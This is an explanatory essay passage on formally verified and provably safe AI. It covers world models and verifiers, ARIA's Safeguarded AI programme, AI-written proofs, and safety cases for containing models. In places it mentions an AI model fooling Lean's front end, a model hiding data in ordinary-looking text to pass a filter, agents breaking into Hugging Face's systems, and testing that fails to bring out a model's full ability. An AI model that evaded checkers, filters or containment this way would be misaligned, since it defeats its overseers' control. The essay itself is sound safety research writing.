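If the failure rate per step, ε, is 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of no failure is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. This bound is easy to calculate, but ε has to be estimated from observation, and a rate measured in ordinary use may underestimate the failure rate of an AI that searches.

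Critics say the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict their results, so good enough models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an AI needs to find just one course of action that works, while a safety proof has to rule out every harmful result of whatever the AI does. An AI could also predict well using a model that no person can understand or check. Their stronger answer is that any method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can criticise them.

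### A controller for a water tank

A small example shows how the three parts fit together. A neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. Once a minute, the network reads the water level and sets the pump's speed.

The world model is a single equation. If h is the level in metres, the level a minute later is

> h + u − d,

where u is the water the pump adds, anywhere from 0 to 0.5 metres, and d is what the town uses, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The model makes no attempt to predict d within that range.

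The specification requires the level to stay between 2 metres, the reserve for fighting fires, and 10 metres, where the tank overflows.

The verifier looks for a rule that keeps the level in range after any single minute. To avoid an overflow when the town uses the least water, u must be at most 10.1 − h, and to protect the reserve when it uses the most, u must be at least 2.3 − h. Every pump speed meets both conditions between 2.3 and 9.6 metres, so the verifier only has to check the network's output near the top and bottom of the tank, which is easy for a small network with one input. If the network passes, a level that starts in range stays there forever, because no single minute can take it out of range.

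This guarantee covers a physical process and would hold however the network had learned to pump, but it depends on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose the sensor reads 0.2 metres too low. When the tank is full at 10 metres, the network receives a reading of 9.8 metres and is allowed to add 0.3. If the town uses only 0.1, the level rises to 10.2 and the tank overflows. The specification also has gaps, since it would allow the network to switch the pump on and off every minute until the motor burned out.

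Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that checks the world model while the system runs, with a simple backup controller to take over if the model fails. Here the monitor could check that each change in level lies between u − 0.3 and u − 0.1. That would catch a jammed pump or a large leak. It would miss the faulty sensor, because a constant error of 0.2 metres does not affect the changes, so the operator would also need a second sensor. The backup controller could shut off the inflow. From a full tank, staff would then have at least 26 minutes before the reserve is at risk if the town uses no more than the model allows, but less if a pipe bursts.

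Engineers routinely write specifications like this. Writing one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the world model would have to cover much of human life. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a proxy for harm might be easier to define, but they warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

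### "The only path"

Two of those co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made the bolder claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people. They reasoned that even a superintelligent machine can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

One proposal is to run powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys stated rules. Chips would block all other code, and the law would require every supplier of powerful hardware to build in this restriction. The deployed programs would mostly not be neural networks, which the proposal's proponents consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover useful methods, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. People would still write the specification, with help from AI.

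The weak point is the claim that something is "impossible", because a proof can establish this only within a model, and attacks such as Rowhammer work outside it. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That may be true when describing only the software, but not when the description also includes the memory chips, the timing of operations and the employee who resets passwords.

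Omohundro has also argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system really has can be proved. The theorem covers statements that are true in every structure satisfying a given set of axioms, but a particular system can be safe without its safety following from any axioms that people have written down. Some programs, for example, never stop, but this can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Omohundro's practical advice avoids this difficulty because he recommends designing systems from the start so that people can verify them.

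### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published five objections to both proposals, and Omohundro answered many of them.

**Proofs are about symbols, not the physical world.** Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Omohundro replied that engineers have reliable models of materials and structures, and that millions of bridges stand because people follow rules based on them. A computer could check that a design follows those rules. This is a good answer for ordinary bridges, but the rules assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every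 rule and still make it collapse.

**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety before operating. Dickson pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro answered that he meant a simpler proof, which would show that the machine could make only sequences that an authorised body had approved and digitally signed. That is far more achievable, but it is a different guarantee, because the authorised body would still have to judge which sequences were safe.

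**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** Even a perfect model of a body or a brain needs data about the particular one being modelled. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro noted that proofs don't always require simulation. For example, the energy of an ideal spring stays constant, so we can prove a limit on how far it stretches without tracking its motion. The proof about the water tank works the same way. Nobody has yet found a comparable shortcut for the effects of a virus or a political rumour.

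**AI will help too late.** Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but not to solve modelling and specification before the dangers arrived. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge, but thought that AI would soon prove theorems at PhD level and translate engineering knowledge into formal language. Both have been partly right. AI now proves theorems very well, but there has been no similar breakthrough in modelling people or societies.

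**A proof doesn't establish that the deployed machine matches the one it describes.** Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs with little need for trust. Dickson replied that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether the synthesiser on the bench matches it. A chatbot's users can't even inspect the machine it runs on. To address this, Omohundro proposes tamper-sensing hardware that erases its secret keys when someone interferes with it, along with verifiable records of how each part was made. Physical attacks on attestation, such as WireTap and TEE.fail, show that this is difficult with current hardware.

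Some of Dickson's criticism applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro than to Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept bounds on probability and expect their approach to work alongside others. Omohundro also narrowed his proposal in his replies, writing that his main concern was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. That requires proofs about locks, chips and software, but not proof that an AI has good intentions.

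Hatfield-Dodds reached a similar view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objects that the three-part scheme shifts the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show matches the world. He would rather list the specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't happen. He also doubts that people can avoid the problem by using AI only as a tool for writing verified software, because ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

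### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

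In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to do the modelling and proving. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled part went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

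In 2026, ARIA made a second change, dropping a planned round of funding for physical applications and turning mainly to cybersecurity. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, but it assumed that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first round of physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion.

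The new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, aims instead to make society more resilient. The plan builds on an earlier American project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

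ARIA cancelled the stages that would have tested the original idea most fully, so we can't learn from the programme whether a gatekeeper would have worked. Its new direction is close to the narrower proposal that Omohundro defended. Such a plan can go out of date quickly, as this one did when AI improved faster than the programme could build a way to contain it. The same improvement also made the proofs much easier to produce.

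### When proofs become cheap

Large machine-checked proofs, such as the one for seL4, used to take years. AI agents can now produce some in days or weeks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work took dozens of agents 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

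Software verification is catching up with formal mathematics, as lean-zip and the verified parts of SymCrypt show. But a software specification can be much harder to check than the statement of a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and any mathematician can confirm that the formal version is correct, whereas an operating system's specification can run to thousands of lines, and someone has to decide whether each line describes what users need.

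If proving takes 90% of the work on a verified program and specifying takes 10%, AI that lets people do the proving with a hundredth of the effort would cut the total work to about 11%. Specifying would then make up more than nine-tenths of what remains. People will be able to verify far more software, and most of the remaining effort and risk will lie in choosing what to prove. Ammann expects the same shift and wants tools that help people examine specifications, for instance by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows.

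A recent case shows how much can depend on the wording of a theorem. SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. In October 2025, its developers announced that they and a partner had verified its core instructions in Lean against the official description of RISC-V processors. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) describes running the official RISC-V tests and finding that one of those instructions was wrong.

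The instruction jumps to an address that it gets by adding two numbers. The standard requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1,001 should lead to address 1,000. SP1 skips this step and rejects the legitimate jump because 1,001 isn't a multiple of 4. The theorem about this instruction assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, in which case the missing step makes no difference. The proof was therefore correct, but it didn't cover the sums for which the fault appears. A comment in the source code noted that the assumption still needed a proof.

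Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, since compilers almost never produce such addresses. But most readers would take "we verified this instruction" to mean that it works for every input the standard allows. To learn otherwise, they would have to read the theorem's conditions, and when proofs take little effort to produce, there will be far more theorems than people can read that closely.

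The proof checker also matters more when AI writes the proofs. Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that a checker is much harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, though DeepSeek's model found a way past Lean's front end. Gunton points to a subtler risk in the part of Lean that translates what people write into the language of its small core. A fault there could make the core accept a valid proof of a statement the author did not intend.

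Independent checkers reduce some of these risks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a basic proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it by hand. Separately written programs such as Lean4Lean and nanoda can recheck finished Lean proofs. Ammann proposes much faster checkers that run in parallel beside the AI. These will probably be more complicated and so more likely to have faults, which is a good reason to recheck important results afterwards with a small, slow checker. A second checker doesn't help if the theorem was badly chosen.

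### Safety cases

A guarantee about a whole AI system will therefore rest partly on proofs and partly on tests, measurements and human judgement. A safety case combines these in a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases.

In a safety case, the author starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it. The author then explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The author also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and either answers each one or admits that it remains open. A proof can serve as evidence, but its assumptions then become claims that also need support.

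The claim "this model cannot leak data from this environment" is too vague to assess, because almost any program can leak a few bits through its timing. A better version is "while it works in this cluster, the model cannot get more than one kilobyte of the listed customer records to anyone without permission to see them". The table outlines a case for this version.

| Claim | Level | Evidence | Defeater |
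|---|---|---|---|
| The list includes all the data that matters, and one kilobyte is little enough to tolerate | Intended behaviour | Written agreement from the data's owners | One kilobyte could hold several passwords |
| No network route leads out of the cluster | Surrounding network | A map of every connection, and attempts to get out | A permitted service has its own connection |
| The model cannot break out of its virtual machine | Compiled code | Proofs about the lowest layer of software, and attack tests above it | A flaw in a part without proofs |
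| Other customers' programs cannot pick up signals through shared hardware | Chip | No other customer uses these machines | The machines share a power supply or storage with others |
| Staff who take results out do not carry records with them | Text | A filter, and human review of each result | The model hides records in ordinary-looking text |
| The cluster in use is the one the reviewers examined | Compiled code and surrounding network | Attestation, and a log of changes | Someone with physical access forges a report |

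The main claim is about what the model cannot do, so none of these claims concerns the model's goals. The argument joining the rows is that data can leave only through the network, the hardware or people. Its most serious defeater is a route that nobody has thought of, which filling in more rows can't rule out.

The case also relies on many assumptions, so it may be less certain overall than reviewers would expect from judging each claim separately. Suppose they are 95% sure of each of the six claims. The chance that all six are true is then about 74% if the claims are independent, and at least 70% however they are related.

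### Adoption, and the danger of paperwork

AI developers have begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes their introduction in November 2026, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have helped to write templates for safety cases. One of them, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), sets out an argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. It lists the ways the model might do harm, chooses test tasks to represent each, and treats failure on the tasks as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Reasons the argument might fail include a poor choice of tasks and testing that doesn't bring out the model's full ability. This type of argument is the simplest to make, but it stops holding as models improve. OpenAI could hardly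 have used it for the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company would have needed to argue from containment or from the model's dispositions, and the evidence for those is harder to interpret.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it should have identified the danger, which came from a very hot air duct close to places where escaped fuel could collect.

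The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and the people preparing its safety case assumed it was safe and saw their job as documenting this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended making the documents shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for danger.

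An AI developer with a product ready for release and a good record so far faces the same temptation. Nancy Leveson, an expert on safety engineering, has warned that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Listing defeaters helps only if someone is free to add to the list and has the power to delay the release. In November 2026, the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* examined gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including gaps in independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release and the power to stop a system.
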